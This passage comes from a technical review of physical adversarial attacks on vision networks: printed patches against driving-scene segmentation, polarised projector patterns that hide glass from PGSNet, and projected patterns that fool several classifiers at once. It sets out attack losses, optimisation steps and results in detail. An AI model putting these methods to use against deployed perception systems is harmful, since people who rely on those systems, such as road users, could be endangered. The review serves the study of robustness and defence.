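| Robust Segmenter, ADE20K | 28.7 | – | 14.9 | 5.3 | 1.1 |

Robust training only slightly reduced accuracy on clean Pascal VOC images and gave meaningful protection against attacks up to about 4/255, the strength used in training. At three times that strength, almost no protection remained. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that SEA contains only gradient attacks, so its results could overstate the robustness of a defence that works by making gradients uninformative.

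### Whether context, scale and skip connections protect a network

When Gu and colleagues attacked PSPNet and DeepLabV3 models with standard training, 100 steps of plain PGD lowered PSPNet's mean IoU on Pascal VOC from 76.6 to 3.4 and DeepLabV3's from 77.4 to 2.9. On Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes, both fell below 0.5. These results count against a broader claim, drawn from Arnab and colleagues' findings, that segmentation networks are hard to attack because they use context, several scales and skip connections. Both networks combine features from several scales and draw on context from much of the image, and the versions attacked had a ResNet-50 backbone, which has many skip connections.

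These features may still slow an attack, and they may help against an attacker who lacks the weights. Gu and colleagues note that the altered images in Arnab and colleagues' study often stopped working after a change of scale. But attacks can transfer well between similar networks. Agnihotri and colleagues computed a 20-step CosPGD attack on DeepLabV3 and used the images against PSPNet, whose mean IoU fell from 76.8 to 1.2. The two networks had the same type of backbone and the same dataset, which makes this an easy case for transfer.

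Architecture also affects robustness to ordinary image corruptions. Kamann and Rother (2019), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models*, tested DeepLabv3+ on almost 400,000 corrupted images and found that some design choices significantly affected its robustness. A model that withstands these corruptions may still be vulnerable to an attack.

Context can even help an attacker who controls only part of the scene, because it can carry the effect of a local change to distant pixels. *Towards Robust Semantic Segmentation against Patch-based Attack via Attention Refinement* (2024) describes IPatch, an attack that changes labels far from the patch. Tests of printed patches for driving scenes show how strong this effect can be on a computer and how much of it remains outdoors.

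### Printed patches on the road

*Evaluating the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving against Real-World Adversarial Patch Attacks* (Nesti, Rossolini and colleagues, 2022) provides the closest physical comparison to a projected pattern. Its attack uses a patch on a billboard to make the network mislabel the surrounding pixels, so the loss leaves out the patch's own pixels. Like SegPGD, the attack separates correctly labeled pixels from mislabeled ones, but it weights the two groups differently. It first rescales their gradients to the same length, so that a large loss on the mislabeled pixels cannot dominate. It then weights the correct group by the share of pixels outside the patch that are still correct. If 80% are correct, that group gets 0.8 and the other gets 0.2.

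The digital tests used patches pasted into Cityscapes images. The table gives mean IoU for the largest patch, which covered just under 9% of the image. The control was a random patch. Of the two optimised patches, one was made with expectation over transformation (EOT) so that it would still work under changes in size, position and noise.

| Network | Random patch | Patch with EOT | Patch without EOT |
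|---|---|---|---|
| ICNet | 60 | 38 | 28 |
| BiSeNet | 54 | 19 | 5 |
| DDRNet | 65 | 45 | 9 |
| PSPNet | 67 | 1 | 0 |

Of the four networks, PSPNet did best with the random patch and worst with both optimised patches. It averages features over large parts of the image, which may have spread the patch's influence, but the networks also differ in other ways. The result is hard to reconcile with the idea that context protects a network.

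Nesti and colleagues then moved to CARLA, a driving simulator, and placed billboards measuring 3.75 by 7.5 metres at three locations. Their scene-specific method uses the simulator's camera and billboard positions to calculate where each part of the patch will appear in each image. The geometric part of a scene model does the same for a projected pattern. EOT, by contrast, places the patch at random positions and sizes. The scene-specific method needed 150 training images per location, and the researchers tested the patch on separate images in which the simulator had drawn it on the billboard.

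The effects were much smaller than in the Cityscapes tests. Compared with a random patch, the patch without EOT lowered mean IoU by at most two points. The scene-specific patch lowered it by 13 points in its two best cases, BiSeNet at the first location (from 44 to 31) and DDRNet at the second (from 62 to 49). Its average drop across all nine combinations of network and location was about six points. In the rounded mean IoU figures, the scene-specific method beat EOT in four combinations, tied in four and lost in one, although Nesti and colleagues write that it won in almost every combination.

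For the outdoor test, Nesti and colleagues collected 1,000 images with a dashboard camera, computed a patch for ICNet and printed it as a poster of one by two metres. They had to use EOT because the scene-specific method requires a digital model of the location. The printed patch changed the labels over a significant area around it, while a random poster did not. Parts of the image far from the poster kept their labels, and the effect weakened with distance from the camera. The main paper shows pictures but gives no outdoor IoU, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Nesti and colleagues conclude that the limited effect raises doubts about whether such attacks are relevant to driving in practice.

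A local effect can still matter if the attacker cares about one object. *On the Feasibility and Generality of Patch-based Adversarial Attacks on Semantic Segmentation* (2022) describes a patch computed in simulation, then printed and attached to a real blue cylinder. The network segmented the cylinder correctly before the patch was attached, but labelled its pixels as a cube afterward. The scene contained only simple shapes, which makes it much easier than a street scene.

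### Promptable models

The Segment Anything Model outlines the object at a point or box marked by the user, without naming it. Agnihotri and colleagues computed attacks on DeepLabV3 and fed the images to Segment Anything. In one example, the model no longer outlined a cow after the CosPGD attack but still did after SegPGD. The researchers present their examples as random samples and give no mean IoU before and after, because the model assigns no classes and its outlines are often finer than the reference masks. A before-and-after comparison would have to use the same prompts on both images and measure how far each outline moved.

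This was also a transfer attack, so it does not show what an attacker with Segment Anything's weights could do. Xia and colleagues had those weights but attacked networks fine-tuned from the public model.

### What this means for ordinary coloured light

None of the experiments with ordinary coloured light described so far measured damage to a segmentation mask, not even those that attacked Mask R-CNN. The main physical evidence on masks comes from experiments with polarised light on a network that segments glass. Any argument that coloured light can damage masks has to rely on the digital attacks and the printed patches.

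The same loss functions work for projected patterns, because a scene model can pass the gradient of any of them back to the pattern. Reweighting the pixels may matter even more with a projector. If a pattern of 25 by 25 cells covers 500 by 500 camera pixels, each cell lights about 400 of them with a single colour. Pixels that are already misclassified could then easily determine the colour of a cell whose other pixels are still classified correctly.

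The attacker also doesn't need hand-drawn labels for the scene. Metzen and colleagues built their targets from the network's own prediction on the unaltered image, and a projector attacker could do the same with a photograph taken before the attack.

The near-zero IoU scores do not apply to projected light, because the attacker in those tests could raise or lower the value of every pixel in the image independently of its neighbours, which a projector cannot do. *Cross-Model Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-time Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) also reports that noise computed for one image does not work on images taken from other angles or in other lighting.

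The robust networks' scores are no better a guide, because SEA and a projector can make very different changes to an image. In the earlier made-up example, the projector could raise a pixel from 0.30 to 0.90, a change of 153/255, while the robust UPerNet had already lost most of its accuracy at 12/255. But SEA could change each pixel freely within its limit, which a projector cannot do. So a network that survives SEA at 4/255 might fail under a bright projected pattern, and a projector might not fool every network that fails under SEA.

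Printed patches share more of a projector's limits, such as a restricted area and changes in viewpoint. But a patch on a billboard has to change the labels of the road and cars around it through context, which worked only at short range outdoors. A projector can light the target object itself, directly changing the pixels whose labels the attacker wants to alter. That could make the attack easier, but daylight weakens a projected pattern far more than a printed one.

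A physical test could separate these effects by measuring IoU for the lit area and for the rest of the image, with plain and random light of the same brightness as controls.

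## 2023 to 2024: polarised light against glass segmentation

The main physical test of projected light against segmentation masks used polarised light. In *Fooling Polarization-based Vision using Locally Controllable Polarizing Projection* (2023, presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2024), Li, Zhong and colleagues attacked PGSNet, a network that finds glass, with a projector whose light looked uniformly white. (They are a different group from the Li and colleagues who attacked face scanners.) They measured IoU under computed patterns, random patterns and unpolarised light, so their results show how much of the damage came from optimising the patterns.

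### Polarisation and Stokes vectors

Light is a wave whose electric field vibrates at right angles to its direction of travel. In unpolarised light, such as light from the sun or an ordinary lamp, the direction of vibration changes randomly. In linearly polarised light, the field always vibrates along one line. Reflected light is often a mixture of the two.

A polarisation camera has tiny filters over its sensor at four angles: 0°, 45°, 90° and 135°. Each filter passes light that vibrates along its own direction and blocks light that vibrates at right angles to it. Software combines the four readings into a Stokes vector, which here has three numbers:

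s₀ = (I₀ + I₄₅ + I₉₀ + I₁₃₅)/2

s₁ = I₀ − I₉₀

s₂ = I₄₅ − I₁₃₅

The total brightness is s₀, which an ordinary camera also records. The other two numbers compare light at 0° with light at 90°, and light at 45° with light at 135°. (A fourth number describes circular polarisation, which these cameras do not measure.) The Stokes vector gives the degree of linear polarisation ρ, which is the polarised share of the light, and the angle of linear polarisation φ:

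ρ = √(s₁² + s₂²)/s₀

φ = ½ arctan(s₂/s₁)

Suppose the four readings at one pixel are 0.40, 0.50, 0.40 and 0.30. Then s₀ is 0.80, s₁ is 0 and s₂ is 0.20. A quarter of the light is polarised, at an angle of 45°.

When two independent light sources reach the same pixel, their Stokes vectors add. The table shows how this pixel changes when a projector adds 0.20 of light.

| Added light | s₀ | s₁ | s₂ | Degree | Angle |
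|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 45° |
| Unpolarised | 1.00 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 45° |
| Polarised at 45° | 1.00 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 45° |
| Polarised at 135° | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | undefined |

An ordinary camera records the same brightness, 1.00, in the last three rows, while a polarisation camera records three different degrees of polarisation. The last row also shows that added light can cancel existing polarisation, because s₁ and s₂ can be negative. This is an advantage over coloured light, which can only make a pixel brighter.

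### A pattern hidden in white light

An LCD projector already controls polarisation at every pixel. Inside it, a first filter polarises the lamp's light, and a layer of liquid crystal turns the direction of polarisation by an amount that depends on the pixel's value. The light then meets a second filter at right angles to the first. By Malus's law, the brightness that gets through is:

I = I₀ cos²θ

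Here I₀ is the brightness before the second filter, and θ is the angle between the light's polarisation and that filter. If the crystal does not rotate the polarisation, θ is 90° and the pixel is dark. A rotation of 60° reduces θ to 30°, and 75% of the light gets through.

The second filter therefore converts differences in polarisation into differences in brightness. Li and colleagues used an adapted projector without this filter, so every pixel emits the same amount of white light and the image exists only as a pattern of polarisation angles. The crystal can rotate the polarisation by up to 90°, so the projector covers half of the 180° range of possible angles.

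People and ordinary cameras cannot see such a pattern directly. Li and colleagues argue that this removes the usual trade-off between a strong attack and an inconspicuous one. However, a bystander can still see that a projector is lighting the scene. Li and colleagues support their claim with photographs, but they report no test with observers and no colour difference such as ΔE. Some surfaces might also make the pattern faintly visible. For example, glass at a slant reflects some polarisation angles more strongly than others, so neighbouring parts of the pattern could differ slightly in brightness.

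*SPIDeRS*, a 3D sensing method also presented at CVPR in 2024, uses the same principle to measure scenes. It sets the polarisation angle of projected light at each pixel and recovers depth and surface properties from a polarisation camera's images. It shows that a polarisation camera can detect a pattern of angles after real surfaces reflect it.

### Why PGSNet uses polarisation

Glass has little appearance of its own, because it mostly shows what is behind it or reflects what is in front of it. Mei, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Glass Segmentation using Intensity and Spectral Polarization Cues*, built PGSNet to use polarisation as an additional cue. (A separate network by Yu, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *Progressive Glass Segmentation*, has the same abbreviation but was not the target of this attack.)

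Reflection from glass polarises light. Physicists split a ray into a p component, which vibrates in the plane that contains the incoming and reflected rays, and an s component, which vibrates at right angles to that plane. Glass seen at a slant reflects the s component more strongly. At one particular angle, called Brewster's angle, it reflects no p component at all, so unpolarised light becomes fully polarised:

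θ_B = arctan(n₂/n₁)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the refractive indices of air and glass. For glass with an index of 1.5, Brewster's angle is about 56°, measured from the perpendicular to the surface. The angle varies slightly with colour, and for a denser type of glass Mei and colleagues report 59.79° for red light and 60.31° for blue in their supplementary material. PGSNet therefore uses separate polarisation measurements for red, green and blue.

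The network has separate branches for the colour image, the angle of polarisation and the degree of polarisation. At each location, a fusion step assigns the three branches weights that sum to one, so the network can in principle rely more on colour where glass has no clear effect on polarisation.

Mei and colleagues trained PGSNet on 3,207 photographs of real scenes and tested it on another 1,304. It reached an IoU of 81.08%, compared with 78.42% for SegFormer, the best colour-only network. When they retrained PGSNet with different inputs, the degree of polarisation helped more than the angle.

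Mei and colleagues state on their project page that PGSNet makes no assumption about the polarisation of the illumination. The network therefore does not need a special lamp, but it may still fail under deliberately polarised light, which everyday scenes rarely contain.

The polarisation cue is fragile even without an attacker. Qiao, Dong and colleagues (2023) found in *Multi-view Spectral Polarization Propagation for Video Glass Segmentation* that PGSNet's predictions were unstable over a video because the degree of polarisation changed so much between frames. Their team overlaps with PGSNet's, which had described the network as temporally stable on its project page.

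### Seventeen photographs in place of a scene model

OPAD and SPAA optimised their patterns through a scene model. For polarised light, such a model would have to predict how every surface changes the angle and degree of polarisation, which depends on the material and on the directions in which light arrives and leaves. Li and colleagues concluded that they could not obtain this information for everyday scenes. Simulation had already been a problem with ordinary light. According to *Projection-based Adversarial Attack using Physics-in-the-Loop Optimization for Monocular Depth Estimation*, the patterns that Daimo and colleagues designed in computer graphics to attack depth estimation worked less well in the real world, because reflectance, room light and camera noise were hard to simulate.

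Li and colleagues photographed each scene with the target camera under 17 projections of uniform grey, at evenly spaced levels from 0 to 255. Each level produced a different polarisation angle. The resulting photographs, called the captured basis images, already include the effects of the projector, the surfaces and the camera.

The attack divides the scene into a grid of square cells and chooses one of the 17 levels for each cell. It predicts the result by copying each cell from the basis image taken at that cell's level. The projector and camera stood side by side and faced the same way, which made the projected grid easy to align with the camera image.

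A choice among 17 separate options has no gradient, so the optimisation works with mixtures. Each cell has an adjustable weight ωᵢ for each basis image, and the softmax function turns the weights into shares that add up to one:

wᵢ = exp(ωᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(ωⱼ/τ)

s = Σᵢ wᵢ(sᵢ − s_b) + s_b*

The Stokes vectors sᵢ represent the basis images. The background photograph is s_b, and s_b* is a copy randomly altered to represent changes in the room light. Without this alteration, the two background terms cancel, and the predicted cell is a weighted average of the photographs.

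The temperature τ controls how evenly the shares are spread. For example, if a cell has only three basis images, with weights of 0, 0.3 and 0.6, then at a temperature of 0.3 the exponentials are 1, 2.72 and 7.39, and their sum is 11.11.

| Basis image | Weight | Share at τ = 0.3 | Share at τ = 0.1 | Final choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0.09 | 0.002 | 0 |
| Second | 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0 |
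| Third | 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.95 | 1 |

Li and colleagues started at a temperature of 0.3 and lowered it gradually, so that each cell came to resemble a single photograph. At the end, they kept the level with the largest weight in each cell.

They needed to lower the temperature because a mixture may describe light that the projector cannot produce. Suppose a cell is an equal mixture of two photographs, one taken under light at 45° and the other under light at 135°. If their contributions to s₂ are 0.20 and −0.20, they cancel, and the software predicts unpolarised light. But each cell of the real projector emits light at only one angle, so once the attacker chooses either photograph, the polarisation returns at full strength.

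With the mixture in place, gradients can pass from PGSNet's output through the formulas for degree and angle to the weights. Differentiating the softmax gives:

ds/dωᵢ = (wᵢ/τ)(sᵢ − s̄)

Here s̄ is the current mixture of basis images. Raising a photograph's weight moves the prediction towards that photograph, and the effect is larger when the photograph already has a large share. In the example, the factor wᵢ/τ is about 2.2 for the third image and 0.3 for the first. The attacker therefore needs no formula for how a surface reflects polarised light.

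### The two-part loss and the update

The attack maximises a loss with two parts:

L = L_BCE + λL_E

The first part is binary cross-entropy, the usual segmentation loss applied to two classes. With y for the predicted probability of glass at a pixel, the second part adds up the values of y outside the true glass region, subtracts those inside it, and divides by the number of pixels N:

L_E = (1/N)(Σ y over non-glass − Σ y over glass)

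In an example image of four pixels, two show glass, with predictions of 0.9 and 0.6, and two do not, with predictions of 0.2 and 0.1. L_E is (0.3 − 1.5)/4, or −0.30. The mean absolute error is (0.1 + 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.1)/4, or 0.20. The two values differ by 0.50, which is the share of the image that shows glass. This share does not change during the attack, so raising L_E is the same as raising the mean absolute error.

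L_E also reduces cross-entropy's focus on pixels that are already wrong, a weakness that SegPGD was designed to fix. If a pixel's true class has probability p, cross-entropy has a gradient of size 1 − p with respect to the network's score, while L_E has one of size p(1 − p), assuming a standard sigmoid output. L_E therefore gives the most weight to pixels with p near 0.5. In the earlier four-pixel example, with true-class probabilities of 0.90, 0.60, 0.20 and 0.05, the wrong pixels had 78% of the influence under cross-entropy. They have 39% under L_E alone, but the equally weighted sum (λ = 1) that Li and colleagues used only reduces their share to 70%.

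Each of the 300 steps changes the weights in every cell by:

ω ← ω + α∇L

The step size α was 1. Li and colleagues describe the update as following the negative gradient, but their formula adds the gradient, which is the right direction for increasing the loss. Unlike PGD, the update needs no clipping, because the softmax keeps every cell within the range of the captured photographs.

For expectation over transformation, they added random noise and blur and varied the background brightness. They left out shifts and rotations because the camera and projector stayed fixed.

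### What uniform photographs leave out

Because Stokes vectors add, a photograph of a lit scene is the sum of what each projector cell contributes. Let R_c(v) be the light from cell c that reaches a particular camera pixel when the cell is set to level v. The true value at that pixel is:

s = s_b + Σ_c R_c(v_c)

A basis image records this sum with every cell at the same level. When the software copies the pixel from a basis image, it therefore treats all the other cells as having the same level as the pixel's own cell. In the real pattern they have different levels, and some of their light may reach the pixel after bouncing off another surface.

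Suppose a pixel receives 0.80 of unpolarised room light and 0.20 from the projector. Of the projector's light, 0.16 comes from the pixel's own cell and 0.04 comes from other cells, reflected off a shiny tabletop. In the basis image for 45°, all 0.20 is polarised at 45°, so the degree of polarisation is 0.20. If the real pattern sets the other cells to 135°, s₂ becomes 0.16 − 0.04, and the degree of polarisation falls to 0.12.

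The error mostly disappears if the tabletop is matt, because a matt surface scrambles the polarisation and light from the other cells then contributes about the same whatever their angle. Li and colleagues note in their supplementary material that the polarisation of incoming light has little effect on diffuse reflections, while mirror-like reflections preserve it well. The prediction is therefore least reliable around shiny surfaces, including the glass that the attack is meant to hide.

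Blur also spreads light across cell borders, which the random blur in the optimisation partly covers. The method does not account for light that bounces between distant cells.

Li and colleagues describe their simulation as extremely precise and show simulated and photographed maps side by side, but they do not report how much the maps differ. A direct test would project random grids and compare the predicted and measured Stokes vectors at each pixel.

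### Results in 11 indoor scenes

Li and colleagues tested the attack in 11 indoor scenes. The camera images measured 612 by 512 pixels, and the cells were 8, 16 or 32 pixels wide. The finest grid had about 4,900 cells and the coarsest about 300.

The table gives averages over the scenes. A stronger attack produces a higher mean absolute error (MAE) and a lower IoU. "Full method" includes both expectation over transformation (EOT) and L_E.

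| Projection | Digital MAE | Digital IoU | Physical MAE | Physical IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpolarised | 0.101 | 0.715 | 0.101 | 0.715 |
| **Cells 8 pixels wide** | | | | |
| Random | 0.204 | 0.461 | 0.167 | 0.509 |
| Without EOT | 0.745 | 0.185 | 0.321 | 0.411 |
| Without L_E | 0.569 | 0.245 | 0.271 | 0.408 |
| Full method | 0.719 | 0.200 | 0.318 | 0.422 |
| **Cells 16 pixels wide** | | | | |
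| Random | 0.246 | 0.489 | 0.287 | 0.449 |
| Without EOT | 0.735 | 0.197 | 0.372 | 0.413 |
| Without L_E | 0.588 | 0.205 | 0.404 | 0.396 |
| Full method | 0.698 | 0.190 | 0.399 | 0.377 |
| **Cells 32 pixels wide** | | | | |
| Random | 0.329 | 0.440 | 0.257 | 0.474 |
| Without EOT | 0.674 | 0.212 | 0.307 | 0.449 |
| Without L_E | 0.680 | 0.254 | 0.342 | 0.367 |
| Full method | 0.678 | 0.250 | 0.347 | 0.361 |

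With cells 32 pixels wide, the full method's projected patterns lowered the masks' IoU from 0.715 to 0.361 in the physical test. The digital test predicted a lower value, 0.250.

Much of the physical damage did not depend on the optimisation, however. At the same cell size, a random pattern lowered IoU to 0.474, a drop of 0.241, which is 68% of the full method's drop of 0.354. The share was 70% for cells 8 pixels wide and 79% for cells 16 pixels wide. An attacker who had the projector but not the network's weights could have done most of this damage.

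The optimisation appears to help more when measured by mean absolute error. Random patterns produced 30% of the physical increase with the smallest cells, 62% with the middle size and 63% with the largest. This difference between the measures makes sense because L_E directly raises the mean absolute error. The full method beat the random pattern by both measures at every cell size, so the optimisation very likely had a real effect. The size of that effect is uncertain because Li and colleagues do not report how much the results varied among the 11 scenes.

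Random patterns also provide an indirect check on the basis images. Their digital and physical IoU values differ by less than 0.05 at each cell size, and neither is consistently higher, so the simulation predicts the average effect of a random grid fairly well. For the full method, physical IoU is higher than digital IoU by 0.222, 0.187 and 0.111, from the smallest cells to the largest.

The optimisation may have favoured patterns that exploited errors in the simulation. It may also have relied on fine detail that blur and slight misalignment destroyed. The second explanation fits the smaller loss with larger cells. The experiment cannot separate either explanation from the effect of light bouncing between cells.

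Li and colleagues conclude that coarse grids work best in the physical world. This is true when measured by IoU, but cells 16 pixels wide caused the highest mean absolute error in physical tests.

They also write that EOT and L_E made the physical attacks substantially stronger, but the results do not support this at every cell size. With cells 8 pixels wide, IoU was slightly lower without EOT (0.411) and without L_E (0.408) than with both (0.422), so neither addition helped by that measure. L_E did raise the mean absolute error there, from 0.271 to 0.318. With the largest cells, EOT clearly helped, lowering IoU from 0.449 to 0.361, while L_E lowered it by only 0.006.

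Two further controls would have made the cause of the damage clearer. The first is uniform light at a single polarisation angle, which might worsen PGSNet's segmentation even without a pattern. The 17 basis images could have provided this test, but the published results give no IoU for them. The second is a colour-only glass segmentation network tested on the same scenes, which should perform equally well under every pattern if the projected light leaves the colour image unchanged.

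Even under unpolarised light, PGSNet's IoU was about ten percentage points lower than on its original test set. The scenes and camera were different, so the attack's measured effect may not be exactly the same under the conditions Mei and colleagues trained the network for.

### False shapes and other polarisation tasks

Li and colleagues used the same method against SfP-wild, a network that estimates the direction each part of a surface faces from one polarisation photograph. Polarisation normally helps this network identify a scene printed on paper as flat. They tried to make it estimate surface directions for an object, such as a cube, that was not there.

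This was a targeted attack, so the optimisation lowered the angle between the predicted surface directions and those the attacker chose. It used cells one or two pixels wide and ran for 500 steps. The table gives the average remaining error for two scenes, and lower numbers mean a more successful attack.

| Cell width and method | Digital error | Physical error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 pixel, without EOT | 25.76° | 43.64° |
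| 2 pixels, without EOT | 26.50° | 41.73° |
| 1 pixel, with EOT | 21.11° | 41.02° |
| 2 pixels, with EOT | 23.08° | 38.23° |

The best physical result was 38° from the target on average, 15° worse than its digital version. Li and colleagues write that the physical results closely match the simulations, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. They do not report the error before the attack or under a random pattern, so readers cannot tell from the numbers how far the projection moved the estimate towards the false shape. The published pictures are better evidence that it had some effect.

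Two other demonstrations needed no optimised pattern. One targeted an algorithm that uses the degree of polarisation to estimate the colour of the lighting. Li and colleagues projected red, green and blue light at different polarisation angles. The light still looked white, but the algorithm estimated that it was cyan, so its correction made the image too red.

The other targeted a network that estimates human pose and body shape, and Li and colleagues did not use its weights. Uniform light polarised at 45° and random grids each changed the network's estimates considerably. They show this result only in pictures, but it adds to the evidence that some polarisation-based systems fail under unfamiliar lighting even without a computed attack.

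### Practical limits

Li and colleagues identify the projector's low brightness as the main limitation and expect the attack to fail often in bright surroundings. Unpolarised room light dilutes the pattern. In the earlier example, 0.20 of polarised light on top of 0.80 of room light gives a degree of polarisation of 0.20. If the room were four times as bright, it would fall to 0.20/3.40, or about 0.06. Li and colleagues write that the attack is highly effective indoors and in dim outdoor scenes, but report only indoor tests on PGSNet.

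Some surfaces are also harder to attack with polarised light. *Revisiting Shape from Polarization in the Era of Vision Foundation Models* (2026) reports that noise can dominate the measured polarisation angle on nearly unpolarised objects, such as a fuzzy white baseball. To change the angle on such an object, an attacker would have to overcome both the surface's scrambling of the light and the camera's noise.

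Access to the scene may be harder to get than access to the weights. The attacker has to display 17 uniform projections and photograph each one with the target camera, or at least from a closely matching view. The camera, projector and objects then have to stay in place until the attack. In the experiments, the projector stood next to the camera. A real attacker would often have to project from somewhere else, which would require a separate step to align the grid and could leave parts of the visible scene in shadow.

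### Follow-up work to 2026

By late 2026, nobody appears to have published an independent replication of the attack on PGSNet, so the IoU figures still come only from one group's 11 scenes. Later projector attacks such as *VIPA* have targeted ordinary image classifiers instead.

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) later used PGSNet in *PolarVis* to test whether their model could generate useful polarisation images from an ordinary colour photograph. They report an IoU of 81.08% with measured polarisation and 74.11% with generated polarisation, so imperfect polarisation data lowered the score by seven percentage points even without an attacker. The lower score is also below the 78.42% that SegFormer had reached from colour alone, although SegFormer is a different network trained for that input.

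The generated images may improve security, though Huang and colleagues did not test this. The images are made only from the colour photograph, so a polarisation pattern that leaves the colours unchanged should not affect them.

Most glass segmentation research does not use polarisation. *Glass Segmentation with Fusion of Learned and General Visual Features* (2026) describes ordinary colour images as the most widely studied input, because colour cameras are cheap and common. A pattern that exists only in the polarisation would not appear in these images, so an attacker with a projector would have to change the visible colours of the scene.

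## 2025 to 2026: patterns that work across models, viewpoints and devices

SPAA computes each pattern for one classifier and one camera position. In 2025 and 2026, some researchers tried to remove both restrictions. Others studied how much of a pattern's effect remains when a cheap projector displays it and a phone camera captures it. Together, they attacked image classifiers, face recognition networks and depth estimators, but no segmentation networks.

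### One pattern for several classifiers

CAPAA ("classifier-agnostic projector-based adversarial attack") keeps PCNet, SPAA's learned scene model, and changes the optimisation. Li and colleagues, who are not the groups of that name that attacked face scanners and polarisation cameras, compute a single pattern against three classifiers at once. For an untargeted attack they minimise:

L = Σ ωₖ · zₖ(Î(x))

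Here zₖ is the raw score that the kth classifier gives the object's true class, and ωₖ is that classifier's weight. Suppose brightening one projector value would lower this score by 0.9 in the first classifier and 0.5 in the second, but raise it by 0.2 in the third. If all three weights are 1, the weighted total falls by 1.2, so the attack brightens the value, even though an attack on the third classifier alone would darken it.

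In a targeted attack, a pattern that only just succeeds in simulation may produce a neighbouring label in the real scene, such as "hen" when the attacker wanted "rooster". Li and colleagues therefore divide the scores by a temperature T before converting them into probabilities. If the only classes are rooster, hen and teddy, with scores of 10, 5 and 4, the probability of rooster is 99% at T = 1, and almost no gradient remains. At T = 5 it is 60%, so the optimisation keeps widening the gap between rooster's score and the others.

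The third change, called attention weighting, is meant to keep more of the pattern in view when the camera moves. Grad-CAM++, a standard tool, maps the image regions that contribute most to a classifier's answer. Li and colleagues average the maps of the three classifiers and multiply the gradient by the result, which concentrates the pattern on the object. The steps then alternate between strengthening the attack and making the pattern fainter, as in SPAA.

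They tested ten objects from the original camera position, from 15 and 30 degrees to either side, and at two other focal lengths. The table gives the untargeted success rate, averaged over four thresholds for visible change, and the colour difference ΔE at the lowest and highest thresholds.

| Method | Success | ΔE, lowest threshold | ΔE, highest threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPAA | 64.68% | 2.25 | 4.63 |
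| Attention, one classifier | 61.75% | 2.09 | 3.92 |
| Three classifiers, no attention | 82.02% | 2.29 | 4.66 |
| CAPAA (both) | 82.02% | 2.10 | 3.83 |

Attention made the patterns fainter but did not raise the average success rate. The gain in stealthiness is small when visibility is held constant. CAPAA succeeded in 86.67% of tests at a ΔE of 3.83, compared with 87.14% at 3.87 for the version without attention. Attention helped most with the faintest patterns.

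Combining classifiers explains the rest of the gap, but the comparison is probably less favourable to SPAA than it looks. Ten objects, seven camera settings and three classifiers give 210 results per threshold. One of SPAA's published rates, 68.73%, does not match any whole number of successes out of 210, but it matches 433 out of 630. Each SPAA pattern was probably tested on all three classifiers, including the two it was not made for. Li and colleagues write that they attacked each classifier individually, which would have favoured SPAA. If each pattern was in fact tested on all three, the gap of 17 percentage points reflects transfer between classifiers as well as resistance to camera movement.

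A smaller test shows more directly how moving the camera affects CAPAA. It used a teddy bear as the target and added a fourth classifier, the vision transformer ViT, to the optimisation. CAPAA succeeded in 93.75% of tests from the original camera position and 48.75% across several positions.

### Classifiers the attack had not seen

Most of these tests used the same classifiers that the patterns were optimised against, although "classifier-agnostic" suggests that a pattern works on any classifier. Li and colleagues also tried four other classifiers in their supplementary material.

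| Unseen classifier | SPAA | CAPAA |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Base | 36.67% | 38.57% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 47.26% | 50.71% |
| MobileNetV3-Large | 54.64% | 58.21% |
| Swin Transformer-Base | 26.67% | 29.29% |

CAPAA's average here is 44%, about half its rate on the classifiers it was optimised for and only three percentage points above SPAA's. The 44% may overstate transfer, because some of these four classifiers may have misclassified certain objects from the side without any attack. Li and colleagues give no error rate for them under plain grey light or a random pattern.

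### A scene model for any viewpoint

PCNet predicts what one fixed camera will record. To average an attack over viewpoints, the attacker needs a model that can render the scene from all of them. *GS-ProCams* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2024) builds one from 2D Gaussians, flat, soft-edged discs placed along the surfaces of the scene. Each disc has a position, orientation, size and opacity. *GS-ProCams* adds the material's colour, meaning the share of red, green and blue light it reflects, and its roughness. A smooth surface scatters light less widely than a rough one and sends more of it in the mirror direction, so its highlights move with the camera.

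To find the properties at a camera pixel, the model follows a ray from the camera through the discs and blends them from front to back:

Wᵢ = αᵢ · (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂)…(1 − αᵢ₋₁)

Here αᵢ is the opacity of the ith disc where the ray crosses it. With opacities of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.9, the weights are 0.6, 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, and 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.18. If the discs reflect 80%, 70% and 20% of red light, the pixel's red reflectance is 0.48 + 0.14 + 0.036, or about 0.66. The same weights give the pixel's depth, which fixes the point in space, and the projector's matrix maps that point to the projector pixel that lights it. This alignment follows from the geometry, so it doesn't have to be learned for a single viewpoint as it does in PCNet.

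The predicted image is:

Î = [f · (κ ∗ G·x^γ) · cos θ + r]^(1/γ_c), clipped to the range from 0 to 1

The projector turns the pattern x into light through its response curve γ and its brightness G, and κ blurs that light over five by five pixels. The factor f is the share of light that the surface reflects towards the camera, which depends on the surface's colour and roughness. θ is the angle at which the light strikes the surface, and γ_c is the camera's response curve. The term r covers room light and light that bounces between surfaces. Bounced projector light changes with the pattern but r does not, so the model only approximates that light.

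Every step has a gradient, so Deng and colleagues could fit all the discs and the projector's properties together by comparing predicted images with photographs taken from many positions. They tested the model in seven real scenes with new patterns. The peak signal-to-noise ratio, a logarithmic measure of pixel error, was 26.65 decibels at viewpoints from the training set and 26.10 at new ones, equivalent to typical errors of 4.7% and 5.0% of the full brightness range. Without the blur κ, the error at new viewpoints rose to 6.2%. Accuracy barely changed when they cut the training viewpoints from 25 to four, but it fell noticeably with two.

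Other researchers use Gaussian scenes for physical attacks without projectors. *R-PGA* (2026) describes a Gaussian scene with adjustable lighting for designing adversarial camouflage. *AdvScene* (2026) compares printed patches in rendered scenes with photographs of the real patches taken from the same camera positions. The rendered scenes predicted the physical attacks better than flat patches pasted into images did, which gives some independent support to testing attacks this way.

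### How VIPA averages over viewpoints

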